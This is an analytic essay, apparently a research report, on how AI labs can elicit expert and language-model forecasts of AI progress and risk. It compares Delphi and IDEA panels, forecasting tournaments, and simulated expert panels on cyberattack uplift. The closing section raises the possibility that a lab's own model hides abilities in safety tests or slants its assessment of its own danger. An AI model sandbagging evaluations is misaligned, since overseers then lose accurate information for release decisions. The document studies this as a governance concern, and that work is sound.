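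The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about a single model are unlikely to be. If the model is much stronger than expected, a panellist who underestimated it may be too low on all ten tests, and one mistake will count ten times in the score. In a study of Dutch flood defences, several seed answers came from each measuring station, so Cooke and Goossens counted the 47 answers as ten when comparing scores with other studies. A lab can reduce the problem by drawing its questions from several models and different kinds of evidence.

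The facilitator should choose the seed questions, collect the panellists' answers before any results come in, and exclude questions whose results some panellists have already seen. In the two-week timetable, the results have to arrive by day 11. Tests that finish by then in the second week would work, but questions about next month's account bans would have to count towards the next exercise. The lab would also need to replace IDEA's four-part question with the three quantiles, at least for the seed questions.

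Scoring people creates a record of who was wrong, which an employer could misuse. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to discourage clients from asking which expert gave a strange answer, but to tell them if they insist, because the client owns the data. In a lab, the client is also the employer, so following this advice would break the promise of anonymity. The outside facilitator's contract should protect the scores as well as the estimates. Cooke and Goossens report that experts overwhelmingly supported being scored, but employees whose managers might see the results could feel differently.

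### From evaluation scores to catastrophes

Cooke and Goossens suggest testing whether seed questions are relevant by asking if the lab would still give an expert who was confident and badly wrong on them as much influence on the real question as someone who did well. If so, the seed questions aren't relevant. The lab probably wouldn't do this when estimating how many hours testers need to get past a safeguard. But an expert's record on hacking benchmarks hardly seems relevant to estimating the chance that an attack causes a billion dollars in damage.

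The flood study is an example of reasonable extrapolation. Its seed questions were about how far measured water levels differed from predicted ones when the water was about two metres above the baseline. The real questions were about the same difference at levels above 3.5 metres. Skill at two metres might not have carried over, but the quantity, the measuring stations and most of the physics were the same. A forecast of a model's test score and a forecast of a catastrophe have much less in common, because the catastrophe also depends on criminals, defenders and luck.

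The calibration score also doesn't show how well experts estimate the probability of rare events, because the smallest probability it tests is 5%. An expert could be perfectly calibrated at 5% and wrong by a factor of 50 at 0.1%, and ten seed questions would not reveal the error.

A lab could therefore use performance weights only for the steps where it has similar seed questions, such as the safeguards step, and equal weights for the rest. No study has tested this mixture on AI risks. If a step has no suitable seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise a more modest aim, such as showing how widely expert opinion varies.

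## Structured forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out

Most experiments on Delphi and performance weights used questions that had little to do with an AI lab's work. Since 2022, several groups have asked experts to forecast AI progress, and events have already overtaken some of the forecasts. These forecasts are closer to what a lab needs because they concern what models will be able to do, and nobody could look up the answers beforehand.

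In an earlier Delphi exercise, published in 2021, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts which questions and techniques AI forecasters should concentrate on. The exercise produced a research agenda rather than dates or probabilities, so there are no forecasts to score.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether experts and skilled forecasters could change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores a few years away to the survival of humanity.

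Participants first made forecasts alone. They then compared reasons in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the institute combined the two groups into mixed teams. Finally, everyone could read arguments from other teams before revising for the last time. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accuracy and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

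Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill and lead both groups to the same good predictions. After four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, the two groups still disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is.

A three-hour online workshop in 2025 also changed few minds. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the workshop, which used the IDEA protocol to forecast who would build the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast. The organisers asked participants to assume that someone would develop this system in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model.

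The organisers invited 26 people from a list of 82. Eleven came, six of them professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. They gave private forecasts with reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organisers also showed them how often the government had led earlier American projects, from 23% of notable AI developments to 78% of megaprojects. After a spoken discussion with a facilitator from RAND, participants made their final forecasts.

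The average probability of a government-led project was 34%. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, so the overall average depended on how many of each took part. With one specialist and ten forecasters at those averages, it would have been 29%.

The organisers concluded that the workshop had little impact, because participants' first forecasts predicted their final ones with an R² of 0.9. R² alone can't show whether people changed their forecasts, since it would have been exactly 1 if all eleven had raised their estimates by ten percentage points. Eight of them said the historical data had led them to raise their main forecast, although the organisers describe the changes as fairly small on average.

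Participants didn't become more certain either. Each gave a 90% range for the answer that an ideally informed and rational forecaster would reach, and the average width went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. One participant's range widened from 2–16% to 0–35%.

Several participants did correct one plain mistake in the later rounds. A separate question asked whether the military or the intelligence services would control a government-led project, and they had overlooked that it assumed such a project existed. Discussion in the Great Barrier Reef study similarly exposed misread questions. It is too early to score the 34% estimate.

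### Experts and superforecasters compared

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the persuasion tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
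| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts were less wrong, but both groups did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

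The experts had no such advantage across all the resolved questions. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where progress was slow. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

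The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. These results therefore give a lab no good reason to prefer either kind of panellist in general. The experts' higher expectations for AI were more accurate, but the four outcomes are so closely related that they are closer to one surprise than four.

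The results for combining forecasts are more encouraging. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions favored the simple rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

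Participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so the institute's estimates of those risks would probably have changed little if it had given more weight to the people with the best scores so far. Finding out who predicts benchmarks best may likewise fail to settle a lab's arguments about catastrophe.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel started with 339 experts. The institute publishes the results with a summary of the panellists' written reasons for their forecasts. It has asked most questions only once.

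Three forecasts show how quickly events moved. They come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Survey dates | Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI agents solved one in September 2026 |
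| November–December 2025 | What will the best score be on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test? | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| April–May 2026 | What is the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

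The Millennium Prize Problem was the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved it. One event doesn't refute a 10% forecast, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. But the forecast looks worse beside others that erred in the same direction.

The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the historical rate alone would give. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many panellists with low forecasts cited this record. Relying on it means assuming that AI would hardly speed up mathematics, which was the point in dispute.

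Other panellists gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought ruled out the earlier dates. The median therefore mixes forecasts of AI's mathematical ability with forecasts of when the prize could be awarded. A facilitator could have noticed the difference after the first round and told everyone which one to forecast.

The miss on the programming test was large, but the score came from only 15 problems, according to a comment under the institute's post. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points. The best models had each solved one when the survey began, and the new model solved five. A lab that writes seed questions about its own tests should check how many tasks each percentage is based on.

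The question about task length started from 1.5 hours on 20 April. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, task length would have to double roughly every seven months. A single model, Claude Mythos Preview, nearly reached 3.4 hours while the survey was still open.

A forecast about biology was out of date even sooner. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters predicted when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts typically expected this after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done it in early 2025. Participants also estimated how much such a model would add to the risk of an epidemic, but nobody can score those estimates yet.

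No elicitation method would have been as useful here as running the test. A panel's time is better spent judging what a result implies, such as whether someone without training could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

### One-round surveys and open forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents answer once, without seeing one another's forecasts or reasons. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

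AI Impacts put that question to some randomly chosen respondents and asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The second group put the 50% date in 2116, almost seventy years later. An occupation consists of tasks, and the survey asked when full automation would be feasible, so the time firms may take to adopt machines does not readily explain so long a gap. In a Delphi exercise, the facilitator could have shown both groups the two dates and asked them to explain or reconcile the difference.

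Respondents to the December 2024 survey also forecast when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60% chance by 2040. But they answered eight or nine months later, and their question also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two methods.

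Forecasters on the public site Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, but that didn't guarantee a better forecast either. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast for its question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question was stricter than LEAP's because it required the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof.

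### Forecasts that ran too fast

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that result.

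In April 2025 a small group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027 with many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. Both men were grading a scenario they had helped write, but they published the individual predictions for others to check.

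Todd, a LEAP panellist, compared the record of several groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

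LEAP's experts expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did, and the leaders seem to have been closer on capabilities. This complicates the case for limiting leaders' influence within a lab. If one of them had joined a panel of such experts, weighting everyone equally would have reduced that leader's influence and probably made the estimate worse. However, Todd's comparison is informal, and executives who predict fast progress also have products to sell and investors to impress. A good record on capabilities also doesn't show that someone judges safeguards or harm well, and OpenAI's leaders underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

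According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Estimates of what a model can do and estimates of what happens after its release can be wrong in opposite directions. In the cyberattack chain, a panel might underestimate the model's hacking ability and overestimate how quickly criminals will adopt it. These errors could cancel out in the final figure and go unnoticed.

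### What labs have asked forecasters

For its 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind had professional forecasters predict when future models would reach high scores on the paper's tests. This method suits a lab well because the lab holds the tests and can run them on each new model to score the forecasters.

According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters before the model's release in March 2023 to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial form of the release would affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each slow the race. OpenAI could release the model only once, so it could not observe what would have happened under the alternatives.

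LEAP has the same difficulty with some of its newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026, which asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress.

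A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. Conditional questions are still useful because they separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about its effects. A lab could use them to compare two sets of safeguards, though it would learn the outcome for only one.

Labs can also poll their own staff. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI had polled employees on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Repeating such a poll would show whether staff changed their minds before or after the evidence changed.

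Even then, a question's wording can spoil the comparison. When LEAP began, one question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and panellists forecast what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after a blogger, titotal, explained the mistake, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

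### Whether more rounds would have helped

The exercises used very different parts of a structured elicitation:

| Exercise | First forecasts | Feedback and later rounds | Weights | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Individual | Three more stages with reasons and team discussion | Equal (median) | Underestimated AI benchmarks |
| IDEA workshop | Private | Pseudonyms, historical data, a spoken discussion and a final forecast | Equal (mean) | Unknown until the system exists, or until 2035 |
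| LEAP | Individual | Published summaries; one early question asked again after nine months | Equal (median) | Underestimated several capabilities |
| AI Impacts surveys | Individual | None | Equal | Far too late on mathematics |

None of these exercises weighted forecasters by their accuracy. The persuasion tournament had the most rounds, and its participants still gave low probabilities to what AI achieved. Nobody ran the same questions without the rounds, so this result doesn't show whether they helped.

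A second round that showed only numbers would probably not have helped, and could have done harm. The forecasters who turned out to be right were often far above the median. In LEAP's survey about the programming test, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure. In Dalkey's experiments, people were drawn more strongly to the median than to the right answer, and the same effect here would have lowered the best forecasts.

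Sharing reasons has a better chance, at least where one person knows something that others don't. LEAP panellists with high forecasts for the Millennium Prize question often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Panellists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it, or dismissed it as corporate talk. A facilitator who passed the statement on might have changed the minds of panellists who hadn't heard of it, though not of those who distrusted the source.

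Todd traces many of his errors to two assumptions. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one. He also projected benchmark scores by adding points, although low scores tend to grow by multiplying. A score that starts at 4% and doubles every year reaches 32% after three years, but adding four points a year gives a forecast of 16%.

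A facilitator can fix the arithmetic by showing everyone a graph with the right scale. Choosing between two trends is harder because the evidence in early 2025 fitted both. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, after more results came in. A panel that argued for another month in early 2025 would not have had those results.

LEAP allows a rough comparison between the effects of arguments and events. In its first wave, in summer 2025, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. When it asked again nine months later, the average among people who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

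The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without team discussions or prizes for persuasion. The 2022 tournament had both for four months, yet the groups' forecasts converged little. This contrast is only weak evidence that superforecasters respond more to events than to experts' arguments, because the questions and many of the people were different. Individual views were also more stable than the averages suggest, since 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

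Although the panellists had accepted that AI would matter more, their near-term forecasts still implied too slow a pace. In the same weeks as the update, they forecast a task length of about 3.4 hours by December, a level that AI had almost reached before the survey closed.

A lab could try to correct this by adding two steps. Before the first round, the facilitator would show panellists how their last forecasts turned out. Before the second round, everyone would see a plain extension of the latest trend, and anyone whose estimate was well above or below it would explain why. The persuasion tournament gives some support for this, because extending the trend beat most individual forecasters. Nobody has tested whether these steps make a panel's forecasts of AI more accurate.

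Raising every estimate because earlier ones were too low would be riskier. Metaculus users who underestimated benchmarks also overestimated computing power, and the tournament's experts were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. A lab would need a separate record of forecast accuracy for each kind of question, and it has none for the most serious harms.

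## Expert panels and AI-model panels on the size of AI risks

Unlike forecasts of benchmark scores, most estimates of how much harm AI will do cannot soon be checked against outcomes. Researchers have collected such estimates anyway, first from specialists and then from language models playing the role of specialists. A lab can judge these panels only by how they reached their estimates and whether the estimates change sensibly when the evidence or the panel changes.

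### From hacking exercises to a probability of harm

A benchmark score shows which exercises a model can solve, but it doesn't measure how much more often criminals would succeed with the model's help. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate this from benchmark results for one step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group has got into a large American company by sending deceptive emails and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%. The specialists estimated how far that chance would rise if the group had full use of a model with no safeguards.

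The organisers described the model's ability using five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the specialists assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task in an online workshop: seven and a half to read and give a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

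Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The organisers also excluded two who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The panel thought the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

That last range is wide mainly because the specialists worked in two groups that disagreed. Group A argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that the exercises are tidy puzzles, unlike real malware work, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

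The discussion seems to have pushed the groups further apart. These are the estimates for the fourth task from the five people who stayed to the end:

| | First estimates | Average | After discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 52% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33.5% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Most of the change came from one person in Group A, who went from 40% to 55% after hearing two colleagues with higher estimates. That person may have heard a good argument or followed the majority. Either way, a lab that ran only one of these groups would have seen its specialists come to agree without knowing that a second group, with the same materials, was settling on a figure 25 percentage points away.

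Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. An organiser could fix most of this beforehand by shuffling the tasks and specifying these details in the question.

### Fifty estimates for one kind of ransomware

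SaferAI, the research organisation behind the pilot, published a much larger exercise in December 2025. It covered nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, SaferAI calculated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

Only one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small companies, had a human panel. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each of the two rounds of the IDEA protocol, they were asked to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who completed both rounds gave 400 numbers. Murray and colleagues, whose methodology the exercise followed, say that one such risk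 model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

The load on the experts affected their answers. One expert gave the same figure for all five levels of AI ability, and another gave a figure about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later repeated the exercise with language models, reports that the experts left blank 13% of the boxes meant for their reasons.

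The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's assumed ability. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. But it means that the least certain factors can also raise or lower the total the most.

Between the two rounds, the spread of the experts' estimates fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on the measure that Lorenz and Fritz used. Yet the experts mentioned the panel's average or other feedback in fewer than 1% of their written reasons, so a reader can't tell from those reasons how much of the convergence came from new evidence.

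### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

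On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. Even with pragmatic measures, no risk fell below 5%. These are the five they considered most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
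| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals measure how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Before revising their answers, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymized comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in on the form, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. The main text of the paper gives the final figures but not how much they changed between rounds, so it doesn't show whether three rounds achieved more than a single survey would have. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others can work this out.

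The percentages have drawn several objections, some from Saeri and colleagues themselves. One is that the levels of harm may not be equivalent across types of harm. After a pilot test, the team raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But if an expert added up losses over the whole period, only $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold, which is very different from a million deaths.

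It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they would change little, the experts may have been rating old dangers that people now associate with AI. A second set of estimates for a world without further AI progress, similar to SaferAI's no-AI baseline, would have helped answer this question.

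The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated the fields they worked in. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other experts. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities for catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for much larger events. One tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Because the events differ in size, the gap between the estimates doesn't show which group is wrong.

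MIT's project summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper makes much the same claim, but it describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The risks also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both of the first two. If there were 18 independent risks, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 15% (0.9^18).

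A lab that relies on the ranking instead of the percentages will still get results that depend on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by estimated severity.

### How a panel of language models works

SaferAI used simulated experts for the eight kinds of attack that had no human panel. Each simulated expert is a copy of a language model instructed to answer as a particular kind of specialist.

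Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller version with two rounds. Copies of a language model filled the five roles on their cybersecurity panel: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy received the same briefing and returned an estimate with a reason. Another copy, acting as mediator, received the answers without the roles attached and wrote a neutral summary of where they agreed and differed. The five then confirmed or revised their estimates. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the whole ransomware exercise took 11 minutes and cost $11 per run.

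Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on questions with known answers. They took three hacking benchmarks, hid the score of one AI system at a time, and had the panel predict it from descriptions and scores of the others. The predictions followed the real scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. On Cybench, panels using GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points, respectively.

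The panels' accuracy came mostly from the briefing rather than from scores memorized in training. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without supplying any of the other results, the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points. The panels also did nearly as well on systems whose results came out after the models' training ended.

That is encouraging for seed questions about forthcoming test results. But the panels were estimating a missing entry in a table and could see the entries around it. Nobody has such a table for billion-dollar cyberattacks.

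AI systems have also become strong forecasters of public events, whose outcomes become known later. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. In September, AI systems also took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

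These results make it hard to dismiss model panels on the ground that language models can't forecast. But the questions resolved within months, and a team of ten competing bots is probably more varied than five copies of one model.

### Human and simulated panels on the same questions

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the human Group A by 5 percentage points on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so both panels were closer to Group A than Group B was. However, a panel that matches Group A necessarily disagrees with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

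The ransomware exercise allows a more detailed comparison. Human and simulated panels gave similar probabilities but very different counts. For the strongest AI in the exercise, the median answers after the second round were:

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
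| Total attempts (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both simulated panels named the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, about equally often, but they arrived at different numbers. The estimated number of attacks is 19 times as high with Opus 4.1 as with GPT-5.1, and a reader could not tell from the panels' reasons which estimate to believe.

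Judged against the human panel, SaferAI's own simulated experts, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, erred in the other direction. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human panel's estimate of the added risk was more than ten times as high in some comparisons. The contrast with Opus 4.1 isn't a clean test, because the prompts differed as well as the models. SaferAI's results for the other eight kinds of attack also rest on simulated experts, so they could be far too low without anyone being able to tell.

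How far a question was from known cases also mattered in a third comparison, on melting ice sheets. For 2050, in the warmer scenario, both simulated panels estimated about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise from the ice, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate was still near half the human figure, while the Opus 4.1 panel's was close to the full figure.

### A misreading that spread through the panel

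One question in the ransomware exercise was about the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five copies multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

Human panels can also share a misreading, but here the four copies misread the question in the same way despite having different roles. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the second round made the error worse. The mediator reported an average estimate of $254,000 and noted that one expert's was much higher. That expert was the copy that had read the question correctly, and it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the copy with the correct reading kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably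 answering a different question.

The copy changed its estimate because it was in the minority, as the human participants in Dalkey's experiments tended to do, even though it faced no pressure from a boss and had no job to lose. After Lorenz and Fritz stated plainly that the question was about victims who pay, all ten copies gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000.

### Influence without rank

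Model panels remove some sources of deference, because the copies have no careers to protect and the facilitator doesn't have to disguise anyone's writing style. But someone still chooses the model, the briefing and the wording, and those choices can affect the result more than a dominant participant in a meeting would. For example, clarifying the ransom question roughly tripled the GPT-5.1 panel's median for the weakest AI, from $180,000 to $575,000. That change corrected a mistake, but someone who wanted a particular answer could introduce a mistake in the same way.

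Because an AI-model panel costs $11 a run, an executive could try 20 wordings for $220 and present the most reassuring result. A lab can guard against this by fixing the models, the wording and the number of runs in advance, having an outsider do the runs, and reporting every result. If the lab also shares the briefing with the outsider, they can change an assumption and rerun the panel, which is hardly practical with nine busy specialists.

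A simulated panel also has no private knowledge of the lab. An engineer who has watched a safeguard fail may mention it in an anonymous rationale, but a language model can use only its training and what the organiser supplies. If managers have filtered the briefing, the panel's estimate will reflect that.

Assigning different roles to AI models adds less variety to their estimates than it appears to. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In the malware exercise, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the results by only two or three points.

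So a final round in which five copies agree to within half a point is almost no evidence that the figure is reliable. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula used earlier for human panels, averaging five copies leaves 96% of one copy's typical error, and averaging 100 still leaves 95%. Averaging three different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would leave 82%. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models. A lab could also report each model's estimate separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a gap as large as the one between 27 and 175 attackers.

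### When a lab's own model assesses the lab's risks

A lab's own best model is an attractive choice for the panel because it is capable, cheap and already cleared to see confidential material, but it may also be the model whose release is under review. If the lab worries that the model is hiding abilities in safety tests, it can't take that model's estimate of its own danger at face value. Nothing in these trials suggests that GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.1 slanted their answers, but the trials weren't designed to detect this.

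Even an honest estimate from a model the lab trained could share the blind spots of the lab's engineers. The model's assessment of which safeguards work may come partly from the same material that convinced the engineers, so an outsider who doubts them has little reason to be reassured by it.

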